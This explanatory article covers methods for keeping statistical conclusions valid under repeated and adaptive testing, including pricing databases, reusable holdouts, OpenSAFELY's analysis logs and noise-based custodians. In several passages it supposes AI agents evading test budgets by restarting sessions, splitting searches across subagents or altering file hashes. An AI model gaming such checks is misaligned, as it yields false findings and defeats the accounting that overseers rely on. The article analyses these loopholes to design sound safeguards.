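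After any series of tests, the remaining budget depends only on the total number of samples users have added. Suppose the budget is 0.05, q is 0.999 and one session adds 100 samples to run a test. The test's threshold is 0.05 × (1 − 0.999^100), or 0.00476. If two sessions add 50 samples each, the first gets a threshold of 0.00244 and the second gets 0.00232, which add up to 0.00476. Twenty sessions that added five samples each would use the same amount of the budget.

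An agent therefore gains nothing by starting a new session or sending its requests through subagents. Unlike ImageNet's organisers, the manager doesn't need to know which sessions belong together, but must process simultaneous requests one at a time.

Aharoni and Rosset also describe versions that add to the budget after each discovery, as alpha investing does. They simulated 100 tests, about 10% of them of real effects, on a database that began with 2,000 samples. All versions found an average of 9.68 real effects. The basic version produced 0.029 false positives on average, and the most generous one produced 0.116. With the most generous version, users usually didn't have to add samples to run tests after the first discovery, and no test from the 78th onwards required new samples in any of the 1,000 simulations.

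These alternative versions control the modified false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate. They also assume that a test's chance of a false positive stays within its threshold whatever the earlier results were. Aharoni and Rosset expect this to be roughly true when different groups study different aspects of the data. The assumption is much less likely to hold when one agent's sessions all pursue the same question, so the basic version is safer in that case.

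### What the guarantee leaves out

The manager can charge only for tests that users declare. An agent with its own copy of the data could run 1,000 tests privately and declare only the best one. The manager therefore has to hide the data, which rules out datasets people have already downloaded and makes it hard for researchers to explore or clean the data. Aharoni and Rosset suggest that the manager could do this work, or could share the data with researchers who promise to use it only as agreed. Sharing the data would again depend on every user declaring every test.

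Genetics is a more natural application. Researchers who search the genome for variants linked to a disease run about a million tests per study, and leading journals require them to confirm major results on independent data. Aharoni and Rosset imagine a shared database of 500 patients and 500 healthy people, used only for this confirmation. A group would search its own data freely and then submit, say, ten variants to the database. Rosset estimates that the group would have to supply fewer than five new samples for a confirmation, compared with hundreds if it collected its own data. An agent could work the same way, running any number of sessions on its own data and supplying new samples only to confirm the results.

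The new samples must also come from the same population and have the same quality as the old ones, which Javanmard and Montanari call a critical limitation. For example, a manager could not extend an old opinion survey with new respondents if opinions had changed since it was taken. For some data, such as the euro-area growth figures in Shin's experiment, new samples arrive too slowly to allow more tests.

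The guarantee also doesn't cover tests that users choose because of earlier answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences, and an agent could choose a different eleventh test after each one, but the budget accounts for only one of those tests.

The danger is smaller than with full results, because a yes or no reveals little. In the earlier pricing example, this database would have returned "no" for every region, so the first session could not have singled out region 14 in its note. But Rosset says that these methods "do not deal with adaptive tests", and an agent's later sessions almost always build on its earlier ones.

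The published work doesn't describe a database that charges real users in this way. The 2011 paper demonstrated the idea on a repository of HIV samples, and *Novel statistical tools for management of public databases facilitate community-wide replicability* (Rosset, Aharoni and Neuvirth, 2014) demonstrated its use in genetics. In a later retrospective, Rosset still listed cultural acceptance, data quality and users gaming the system as practical problems.

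## A database that charges for each query without knowing who asks

Saharon Rosset, one of the designers of the Quality Preserving Database, later worked with Blake Woodworth, Vitaly Feldman and Nathan Srebro on a database that also covers adaptive tests. Their paper *The Everlasting Database* describes a server that answers an unlimited number of questions about a population, charges for each one and spends the income on new data.

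Woodworth and colleagues assume that limits per user are nearly impossible to enforce. People can open extra accounts, as Baidu's team did on ImageNet, or work in groups. They also share answers through collaboration and published papers, and nobody can reliably check whether an earlier answer prompted a new question. Agents create the same difficulties in ordinary work. A new session is like a new account, subagents are like a group, and a note passes on an answer. Their server therefore keeps no user accounts, and its prices depend only on the questions and the order in which they arrive.

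### Why adaptive queries use up data faster

A query here is a request for the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 across a population, such as the share of customers who would pay a new price or the error rate of a model. The server estimates this average from a sample. A query is adaptive if the user chose it based on earlier answers from the same sample.

A small sample can answer many queries if users fix them in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. It shows that 185 samples are enough to estimate one average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and that 645 are enough to estimate 10,000 averages this accurately, all at the same time. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as the sample grows, so the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

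This calculation fails for adaptive queries. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that if the server returns exact sample averages, the number of samples needed can grow in proportion to the number of queries.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how this happens in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst looked for attributes correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. No classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout.

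Each chosen attribute by itself would have predicted the holdout labels correctly only about 50.6% of the time, which is an ordinary chance error. But the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes, and that single adaptive step was enough to make the attributes' errors all point in the same direction and add up.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. For each query, it computes the average on the training data and on the holdout. If the two averages are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the holdout average is similar. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget for overfitting. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the analyst from overfitting to the holdout.

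The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data. It hides the effect of any single record, so an answer is informative about the population but reveals very little about the particular sample. This protection survives any further processing, so an agent can't extract more about the sample by combining the answers, giving them to a subagent or saving them in notes. Each answer still leaks a little information. Over M answers the leakage grows roughly with √M, so the amount of data needed to keep the answers accurate also grows roughly with √M.

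A holdout of n records can answer a number of queries exponential in n, as long as no more than about n² of them overfit. Thresholdout stops answering when this budget for overfitting queries runs out. The Everlasting Database adds a way to pay for more data then.

### How the database answers a query

The operator first chooses a tolerance, which is the largest error an answer may have. The server then works in rounds:

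1. It buys two separate samples of equal size, S and T.
2. For each query, it computes the average on S and the average on T.
3. If the two averages differ by at most half the tolerance, it adds a little random noise to the average from S and returns the result.
4. If they differ by more than that, the query has probably overfitted to S, and the round ends. A round also ends when it reaches a preset number of answers.
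5. The server releases S and T to the public, buys two new samples three times as large, and answers the waiting query in a new round.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.1. If a query averages 0.52 on S and 0.49 on T, the gap is 0.03, so the server returns 0.52 plus noise of at most 0.025 in either direction. If an analyst used the answers to build a useless classifier that was right 63% of the time on S but only about 50% of the time on T, the gap of about 0.13 would end the round.

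Every answer is within the tolerance because its three possible sources of error add up to at most that amount. The noise contributes at most a quarter of the tolerance, and the gap between S and T at most half. The average on T is also within a quarter of the tolerance of the true average, with high probability, because users never see an answer based on T. Until the round ends, they learn only that T has agreed with S so far, so they can't tune their queries to T. Their queries can therefore be treated as if they had all been fixed in advance, regardless of who asks them or why.

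### The low price and the high price

The database charges a low price for every query, and the price falls as the database gets more use. For query number i, the price is the cost of 96 / (tolerance² × i) samples. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is the cost of 9,600 samples for the first query, 96 for the hundredth and about one for the ten-thousandth.

Whoever submits a query that ends a round early pays a high price. If S and T each hold N samples, the next round needs 6N samples, and the price is their full cost minus the money the server already has. If a round lasts until its preset limit, the low prices have already covered the new data, and nobody pays the high price.

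The preset limit on queries rises extremely fast from one round to the next. Suppose the operator accepts a 2.5% chance that even one answer will ever miss the tolerance of 0.1. The published formulas then give the first round 9,135 samples in each half and a limit of 569 queries. The second round has 27,406 samples in each half and a limit of more than two trillion queries, so in practice only overfitting would end it.

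This design charges for the damage that adaptive queries cause without having to identify which queries are adaptive. A user who fixes every query in advance is very unlikely to end a round early, so they will almost certainly pay only the low price. Someone who adapts queries without overfitting also pays only the low price.

### How the total cost grows

Woodworth and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the total cost of M queries that hold with high probability. If a user fixes the queries in advance, the cost is at most of order log M. If the queries depend on one another in any way, but not on answers to anyone else's queries, the cost is at most of order √M, apart from logarithmic factors. The table ignores those factors and all constants. Its last column shows how the cost would grow if the server bought a fresh sample for every query.

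| Number of queries (M) | Fixed in advance (ln M) | Dependent on one another (√M) | Fresh sample for each (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Going from 100 queries to 10,000 doubles the logarithm and multiplies the square root by ten. At 10,000 queries, the square root is about 11 times the logarithm. An agent that can list its queries before seeing any answers therefore has a good reason to do so.

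No practical method can do much better than the square root. Dwork and colleagues' 2014 paper also describes a method that needs far fewer samples for adaptive queries, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables in the data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can answer many more than n² adaptive queries from n samples.

### Splitting a search across sessions

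Suppose an agent sends 10,000 queries from one session, and another operator splits the same queries among 20 subagents, 500 each. If the queries arrive in the same order, the server gives the same answers, apart from the random noise, and charges the same total. Restarting an agent has no effect either, because the server keeps the query count and the current samples.

For the cost guarantee, sessions that read one another's notes count as a single user. Ten such sessions with 20 queries each make 200 dependent queries, so the bound on their combined cost scales with √200, or about 14.

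The accuracy guarantee does not depend on how the operator divides the search. In the earlier pricing example, the settings above would give at least a 97.5% chance that the estimates for all 20 regions, including the highest, are within the tolerance. The second session could repeat the query for region 14 without making that estimate less reliable.

Identity still matters for collecting payment. A session that triggered the high price could leave without paying, and the server would have no new data. The published design doesn't cover unpaid charges, but a real database would probably need deposits.

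### What the database can't do

Like the Quality Preserving Database, the server needs a supply of new samples from the same population, and it must control all access to its current samples. Agents can explore public data freely, including the samples that the server releases after each round, and use the server only to check what they find.

With the settings above, a single query that ended the second round early could cost as much as 164,000 samples, and this maximum triples with each round. The cost guarantee doesn't cover someone who builds on other people's published answers, unless the queries from all of them count as one group. After a long chain of work by others, a researcher could unknowingly submit the query that ends a round and have to pay for all of the new data.

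Woodworth and colleagues describe a second version that uses Thresholdout in each round to spread the high price over many queries. This makes prices predictable but gives up most of the savings. The operator chooses a setting p between 0 and 2/3, and the cost is then of order (ln M)^(1/p) for M queries fixed in advance and B^(1/(2−3p)) for B adaptive ones. With p at 1/3, the figure for 10,000 fixed queries rises from about 9 to about 780, while the cost of adaptive queries grows in proportion to their number.

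The answers are estimates of averages, not p-values, but a user can still test a hypothesis by rejecting the null when the estimate differs from the null value by more than the tolerance. With the settings above, the chance of even one false rejection is at most 2.5%, however many hypotheses users test, so this rule controls the family-wise error rate. But with a tolerance of 0.1, users can count on detecting only differences above 0.2. Detecting smaller differences requires a smaller tolerance, and halving the tolerance takes four times as much data.

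Subgroups make this worse because each answer is an average over the whole population. If region 14 has 5% of the customers, a 20-percentage-point rise in its purchase rate raises the overall average by only one point. Detecting that change reliably would require a tolerance of 0.005 and about 7.3 million samples to open the database.

The growth rates also leave out very large constants. For 10,000 dependent queries with a tolerance of 0.1, the explicit limit in the cost theorem is about 11 billion samples, while buying 645 fresh samples for every query would take about 6.5 million samples. By these formulas, the database's limit falls below the fresh-sample total only after nearly 200 billion queries. The limit is a worst case, and Woodworth and colleagues expect that a tighter analysis could reduce it, but it gives no practical assurance to an agent that runs a few thousand tests. Rosset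 later listed large constants, a large initial dataset and unbounded costs as the database's practical problems.

Users who fix their queries in advance pay much less once the database has already answered many queries. The first 10,000 such queries would together pay for about 94,000 samples, but 10,000 that arrived after a million others would together pay for only about 96 samples.

### Later work

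Two of the database's designers, Srebro and Woodworth, helped to study how useful these guarantees are in practice. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) found that adding noise gave a better guarantee than splitting the data only when both the dataset and the number of queries were large. Better proofs can't fully solve this, because in one setting with 5,000 records, a deliberately harmful series of queries produced errors within a factor of 2.5 of the paper's improved limit on the error of noisy answers.

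They therefore proposed Guess and Check, which adjusts to how much a user actually overfits. Any method can guess an answer and a margin of error from one part of the data, and the program checks the guess against a hidden part. The user receives the guess unchanged if it passes. If it fails, the user receives a rounded answer from the hidden part, and later guesses must pass a stricter check. For plausible series of queries, this improved on the worst-case guarantees by orders of magnitude.

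The Everlasting Database also has to stop using its old samples at the end of each round, because the proofs available in 2018 didn't allow it to add new data to old. Marchant and Rubinstein (2024), in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*, prove the first guarantees for a dataset that grows while users query it. The amount of data needed still grows with the square root of the number of adaptive queries, and the possible error increases with the ratio of the dataset's final size to its initial size. Their work doesn't include a pricing system, but it could help a future database keep its old samples.

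Researchers have also begun to apply these ideas to AI agents. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes the simplest approach and tests each update an agent proposes to itself on a fresh sample, which the operator collects after the agent has finalised the update. Other methods reuse the data but return less information. In the experiments with short prompts, Bertran and colleagues also ran agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well on untouched data as agents that saw full scores, so giving an agent less detailed feedback may do little harm to its results.

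Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, base a guarantee on this kind of limited feedback. In their method, REUSE, an agent proposes several changes to a system in each round and learns only which one, if any, the evaluator accepted. The evaluation data can therefore influence later proposals only through the history of decisions, and the number of possible histories is finite. With eight proposals per round, nine rounds with two acceptances have 2,304 possible histories. REUSE divides its error budget among the tests that could follow every possible history, so it accounts for the tests an agent would have run if the data had been different.

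Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that classify types of forest, with 200 rounds per run and 2,000 evaluation records. Over 30 runs, a method that always accepted the best-scoring change accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no real improvement. REUSE accepted about 96, all of which were real improvements according to a separate set of 50,000 records. A Bonferroni correction also avoided false acceptances, but its final programs were only 2.35 percentage points more accurate than the starting program, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. This is likely partly because REUSE uses much more of its error budget in the early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find. With 10,000 evaluation records, the gains were nearly equal, at 6.90 points for Bonferroni and 7.19 for REUSE.

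The REUSE guarantee covers a single run and requires evaluation data that had no influence on the starting system. The guarantee does not hold if an operator starts a new run from a system that an earlier run improved using the same evaluation data, even though the new run's log begins at round one. To keep the guarantee, the operator would have to continue the earlier run's count of rounds and acceptances.

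## Data custodians that record every analysis or hold back fresh data

The Quality Preserving Database and the Everlasting Database both need a custodian that hides the data and runs every query itself. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records in England, already works this way on a national scale. It publishes a log of every analysis, but it doesn't set significance thresholds or charge for each test. Custodians can instead record only who downloaded which data, or they can withhold or distort some of the data so that nobody has to count the tests in a search.

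### How OpenSAFELY runs an analysis

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford leads the development of OpenSAFELY. The software runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of electronic health records to the National Health Service (NHS). According to OpenSAFELY, a study goes through four steps:

1. The researcher writes the analysis code outside the data centre and tries it on dummy data, which are artificial records with the same structure as the real ones.
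2. The platform runs the code on the real records, which the researcher never sees.
3. The researcher looks at the results, mostly tables and graphs, inside a secure environment.
4. At least two trained people check that a result can't identify anyone before it leaves that environment.

The software generates the dummy data without using the real records, so an agent could run any number of tests on the dummy data and learn nothing about real patients. To search the real records, it would have to send its code through the platform, which logs it.

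Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *OpenSAFELY* that the public log encourages researchers to start from a clear hypothesis and discourages exhaustive searches of one dataset. That is plausible, but their evidence concerns openness rather than these effects. All 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers listed on PubMed in January 2024 had public code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of medical papers in general.

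### What the log shows and what it leaves out

OpenSAFELY's *Event log* lists every request to run code, with the project, the user, the start time, the number of jobs and whether the request succeeded. *User, project, and organisation Event Logs added* (2023) describes further pages that group the requests by user, project or organisation. A project's page would include all of its requests, however many sessions or subagents had written the code. If the operator moved the search to a second project, the *Event log* would still list the requests from both projects.

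But the number of requests or jobs doesn't show how many tests were run. The 25 requests that started between 4 and 12 September 2025 ranged from one job to 904. A job may only draw a graph, or it may test a hundred outcomes in a loop, so a reader has to go through the code to count the tests. Researchers can keep that code private while they develop an analysis, for up to 12 months after it first runs on real records.

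The status column also doesn't show whether a request ran any tests. Eleven of the 25 requests failed, but one of them had finished 222 of its 224 jobs. If the researcher saw those results and then ran the analysis again, any tests in those jobs would count. Another request failed after one of its 904 jobs. That job probably contained no tests, because the first job in a study usually just extracts the data.

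The public also can't see most unreleased results, although outsiders can work out which tests a researcher ran. Each job writes its own log file, but under OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* these files almost never leave the secure environment.

The log does not record work done on released results. Suppose a researcher exports a table that gives the number of heart attacks among treated and untreated patients in each of ten age bands. Anyone with a spreadsheet can merge neighbouring bands and test the treatment in 55 different age ranges (10 × 11 / 2), but the log would show only one job.

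### Current scale and the position of AI agents

By spring 2026, OpenSAFELY had supported over 200 projects at 30 organisations, with over 100 published outputs. Some of those projects are unfinished. Readers can use the public project list to look for studies that ended without a publication, which they couldn't find by searching journals. Request numbers had reached 26,291 by 12 June 2026, according to OpenSAFELY, although these include internal tests and requests with nothing to run.

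*Understanding ehrQL Feature Usage in OpenSAFELY for Health Research* (Okafor, 2025) gives the number of patient records as over 58 million. In January 2026, however, the records that Optum holds were temporarily closed to research. OpenSAFELY's minutes from that month (OpenSAFELY, 2026) record a first contract to restart the service at Optum. By then, according to the minutes, over 80% of GP practices had agreed to activate the service for research on topics other than COVID-19.

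Applications for such research opened in February (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news*, 2026). Each project team now pays NHS England a flat fee of £25,000 a year before tax, according to OpenSAFELY, however many tests it runs. Opening the records to every medical topic also makes it harder to decide which tests form a family, since many teams will now ask unrelated questions about the same patients.

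OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy*, last updated in October 2025, bars researchers from running large language models, generative AI, random forests and neural networks on the records without special permission, partly because of computing costs and the difficulty of checking the outputs. The policy doesn't mention agents that write ordinary regression code outside the platform. Such an agent would get feedback slowly, because checking a release can take up to a week or sometimes longer. But a researcher who had seen the results in the secure environment could tell the agent what to try next without waiting for that check. The log would show the researcher's name and the code, but not that an agent had written it.

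AI may also help with auditing. The Bennett Institute (2026) describes CodeBot, a prototype that compares a paper with its analysis code and flags discrepancies, such as a control variable that appears only in the code. Its developers report that it performed well on OpenSAFELY projects. A similar tool could count the tests in each job, making it much less work to turn the log into a ledger of tests.

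### Logging downloads instead of tests

Few repositories could run every user's code. Scott and Kline (2019) propose a lighter system, modelled on library records, in *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout*. The repository logs who took out which data and when. A researcher who registers a hypothesis before taking out the data can then prove that the hypothesis came first. Registration alone can't prove this for public data, because a researcher may have looked at the data before registering, as Echenique and He (2021) point out in *Screening p-Hackers*.

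Suppose a repository splits the customers in the earlier pricing example into two random halves. The company downloads the first half, and its agents search it without limit and settle on a hypothesis about region 14. The company registers that hypothesis on 10 March and downloads the second half on 11 March. As with Shin's holdout, a single test of the hypothesis on the second half can use a threshold of 0.05.

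The log doesn't record tests run after the data leave the repository. If the agents went on to test all 20 regions on the second half, the log would still show one download, and only the registration would reveal that 19 of the tests were unplanned. The log also has to list the company as the borrower, not the session, because a new session can open files that an earlier one downloaded. Even then, the log can't rule out that a colleague shared the data or that a language model was trained on them.

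### What counts as the same dataset

Any ledger for a dataset needs a rule for recognising that dataset. It is safer to identify the individual records, such as patients, customers or quarters, than the file. Software often identifies a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, and changing a single character changes the hash. If the ledger relied on the hash, an agent that sorted the rows or deleted an empty column would get a new ledger with a full budget.

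A copy or subset then keeps the ledger of the original, because its records come from the original. If an agent saves region 14 as a separate file after comparing 20 regions, a test on that file still has a multiplicity of 20. Joining weather data to the sales figures adds columns that make new hypotheses possible, but the agent has already searched the sales figures. The merged file should therefore inherit their ledger, and also the weather data's ledger if anyone has searched that data.

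Updates are harder because they mix old and new records. Suppose an agent searches many outcomes, none with a real effect, and finds one with a Z-statistic of 2.5 (p = 0.012). The custodian then adds 10% more records. If the agent repeats the test on the whole updated file, the result will still be significant at 0.05 about 92% of the time, because most of the records are the ones that produced the original result. If it tests only the new records, the chance is 5%. The custodian should therefore keep the old ledger for the updated file, but the agent can use the new records for a fresh test if it analyses them separately.

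Nab and colleagues explain that TPP rebuilds its OpenSAFELY database every week as patients change practices and doctors correct old entries. If datasets were identified by hash, these rebuilds would be counted as 52 new datasets a year, although most of the patients stay the same. Copies are less of a problem because OpenSAFELY doesn't let researchers take away even small parts of a dataset.

Tests on separate records can still belong to one family. The 20 regions share no customers, for example, but a joint claim about them puts their tests in the same family. A ledger therefore has to store which records each test used and which question it was meant to answer.

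### Sage and privacy budgets for blocks of data

*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes Sage, a system that already attaches a budget to data in this way, although for privacy. Sage is meant for companies that keep training models on a stream of user data. Each model can leak a little about the people in its training data, and differential privacy measures this leakage as a privacy loss, ε. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

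Sage divides the stream into blocks, for example one for each day, and gives every block the same privacy budget. It deducts a training run's privacy loss from every block the run uses, no matter who started the run. When a block's budget runs out, Sage retires the block, and training continues on newer ones.

Suppose each day has a budget of 1. One model uses Monday and Tuesday with a loss of 0.4, a second uses Tuesday and Wednesday with a loss of 0.5, and a third uses Wednesday and Thursday with a loss of 0.4. The losses now total 0.9 each for Tuesday and Wednesday, and 0.4 each for Monday and Thursday. A fourth model with a loss of 0.2 could use Monday or Thursday, but not Tuesday or Wednesday.

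This handles subsets and merges, since a run that combines several blocks adds its privacy loss to each block's total. If each person's data are in only one block, the privacy loss for the whole stream is the largest loss in any one block, which is 0.9 here, rather than the three models' sum of 1.3. But false positives accumulate across blocks, so an error ledger for multiple tests would have to add up the thresholds over all the blocks in a family.

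Privacy loss also doesn't depend on a query's purpose or on what the analyst reports, so Sage doesn't need to group related queries. A privacy budget can't be refilled by a discovery, as a budget for false discoveries can, because lost privacy can't be restored. The two budgets do overlap in one way. Dwork and colleagues showed in their work on reusable holdouts that the noise that protects individuals also limits how closely an analyst can fit hypotheses to a particular sample.

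### Brain Researcher: a pattern that weakened on new sources

An agent system can also follow its search with a test on fresh data. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system for analysing brain scans. Before a confirmatory analysis, a researcher fixes the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success. The software seals this plan with a hash, which makes any later change detectable.

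In one study, the agent explored TRIBE v2, an AI model that predicts brain activity from video, sound and language. It examined how the model's internal representation of sounds changes between early and late layers, comparing all 15 pairs of six sound categories in 48 recordings from four collections. The pair with the largest change, tools and voice, was inconsistent across the collections. The agent instead suggested speech and tools, which ranked third but changed in the same direction in all four.

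The researcher approved this choice and fixed the prediction that speech and tool sounds would be closer together in the late layers. The measure was the distance between the average speech sound and the average tool sound, divided by the typical spread within a category. The agent then tested the prediction on four sets of 48 new recordings.

| Recordings | Change in separation from early to late layers | Collections that moved as predicted | Outcome |
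|---|---|---|---|
| First new set, same collections | −0.69 | 4 of 4 | Met the criterion |
| Second new set, same collections | −0.45 | 4 of 4 | Met the criterion |
| Third new set, same collections | −0.55 | 3 of 4 | Met the criterion |
| Four new collections | −0.20 | 3 of 4 | Not significant (p = 0.132) |

In the first three sets, 11 of 12 comparisons went in the predicted direction. That looks convincing, but Chen and colleagues had not planned a significance test for these sets, and each set drew new recordings from the same four collections. New recordings guard against a lucky choice of recordings, but the result could still depend on a peculiarity of the collections.

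The researchers had declared one primary and three secondary hypotheses for the new collections in advance. The p-values were 0.132 for the primary hypothesis and 0.054, 0.161 and 0.352 for the others. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of four p-values by four, the next by three and so on, and raises any corrected value that is lower than the previous one to match it. This gives 0.396 for the primary hypothesis and 0.218, 0.396 and 0.396 for the others. The pattern would have failed without the correction too, because all four uncorrected p-values were above 0.05.

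The effect may still exist. The average change was in the predicted direction, though only about a third as large as in the earlier sets, and a test with four collections of 12 recordings each can easily miss a small effect. Without the last test, a reader would have seen three successes in a row.

A second study had no new people on whom to test the chosen method. The agent tried 116 ways of predicting people's behaviour from brain scans in the Human Connectome Project, and 104 returned a score. The researcher settled on one method, which beat a published one in 37 of 40 comparisons on four further behavioural measures. But the comparisons came from repeatedly splitting the same group of people. After correction for multiple tests, none of the four improvements was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.21.

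Like each of Shin's logs, Brain Researcher's record covers a single run, so counting tests across runs would still need a ledger kept outside the runs. The automatic review can also miss errors. In another study, it didn't catch an agent counting any significant result as support for a hypothesis, even when the effect went in the wrong direction. A person found the error by reading the code.

### Withheld data and deliberate noise

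A custodian can avoid counting the tests in a search by withholding some records and using them only to check the final result, much as Shin did with the later years of the growth data. This leaves everyone else with less data. Suppose a study of all the records would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at a threshold of 0.05. If the custodian withholds 30% of them, a test on the public part has a 65% chance, and a test on the withheld part has about a 34% chance. Outsiders also can't check the withheld records for errors, because records they have seen can no longer serve as a fresh check.

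Echenique and He propose adding random errors, which they call dissemination noise, to a dataset before releasing every record. The US Census Bureau already does this to protect privacy. The errors create false patterns in the public version that the custodian can recognise by checking the original. People who search without a hypothesis are likely to pick one of these patterns, much more so than people who test a specific idea.

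In their model, a dataset has N people, a yes-or-no outcome and an unlimited number of yes-or-no attributes. One attribute causes the outcome and matches it perfectly. The custodian flips each attribute entry with probability q and leaves the outcomes unchanged. A researcher then proposes a cause, and a policymaker accepts it only if it matches the outcome for every person in the original data.

With so many attributes, an uninformed searcher can always find one that matches perfectly in the public version. For each person, the chance that the original entry also matches is 1 − q, so the proposal passes with probability (1 − q)^N. With 50 people and an error rate of 5%, that is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Without the noise, it would be 100%. An informed researcher has only two candidates, the true cause and its exact opposite. In the public version, the true cause still matches for about 95% of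 people and its opposite for about 5%, so the researcher will almost certainly choose correctly.

Real effects are rarely this clear, so the noise hinders honest researchers more in practice. If half the people have an attribute, flipping 5% of the entries shrinks its correlation with the outcome by 10%. A researcher would then need about 23% more data to detect the same weak effect, or about 56% more if 10% of the entries were flipped.

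Echenique and He compare their proposal to using the whole original dataset as a holdout. They consider it more suitable than an ordinary holdout when records depend on one another, as in a time series or a social network, because such data are hard to split. The public gets a noisy version of every record, but nobody outside the custodian can reproduce a result exactly. The custodian must give everyone the same noisy version, because if each download had fresh errors, an agent could compare 20 copies and recover nearly all the original entries.

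Both approaches still require the custodian to count the final checks. The model allows each researcher one proposal. If an agent could restart and submit ten different false patterns, each with an 8% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 55% of the time. The custodian would have to limit the total number of checks on the dataset or be able to tell which proposals came from the same operator.
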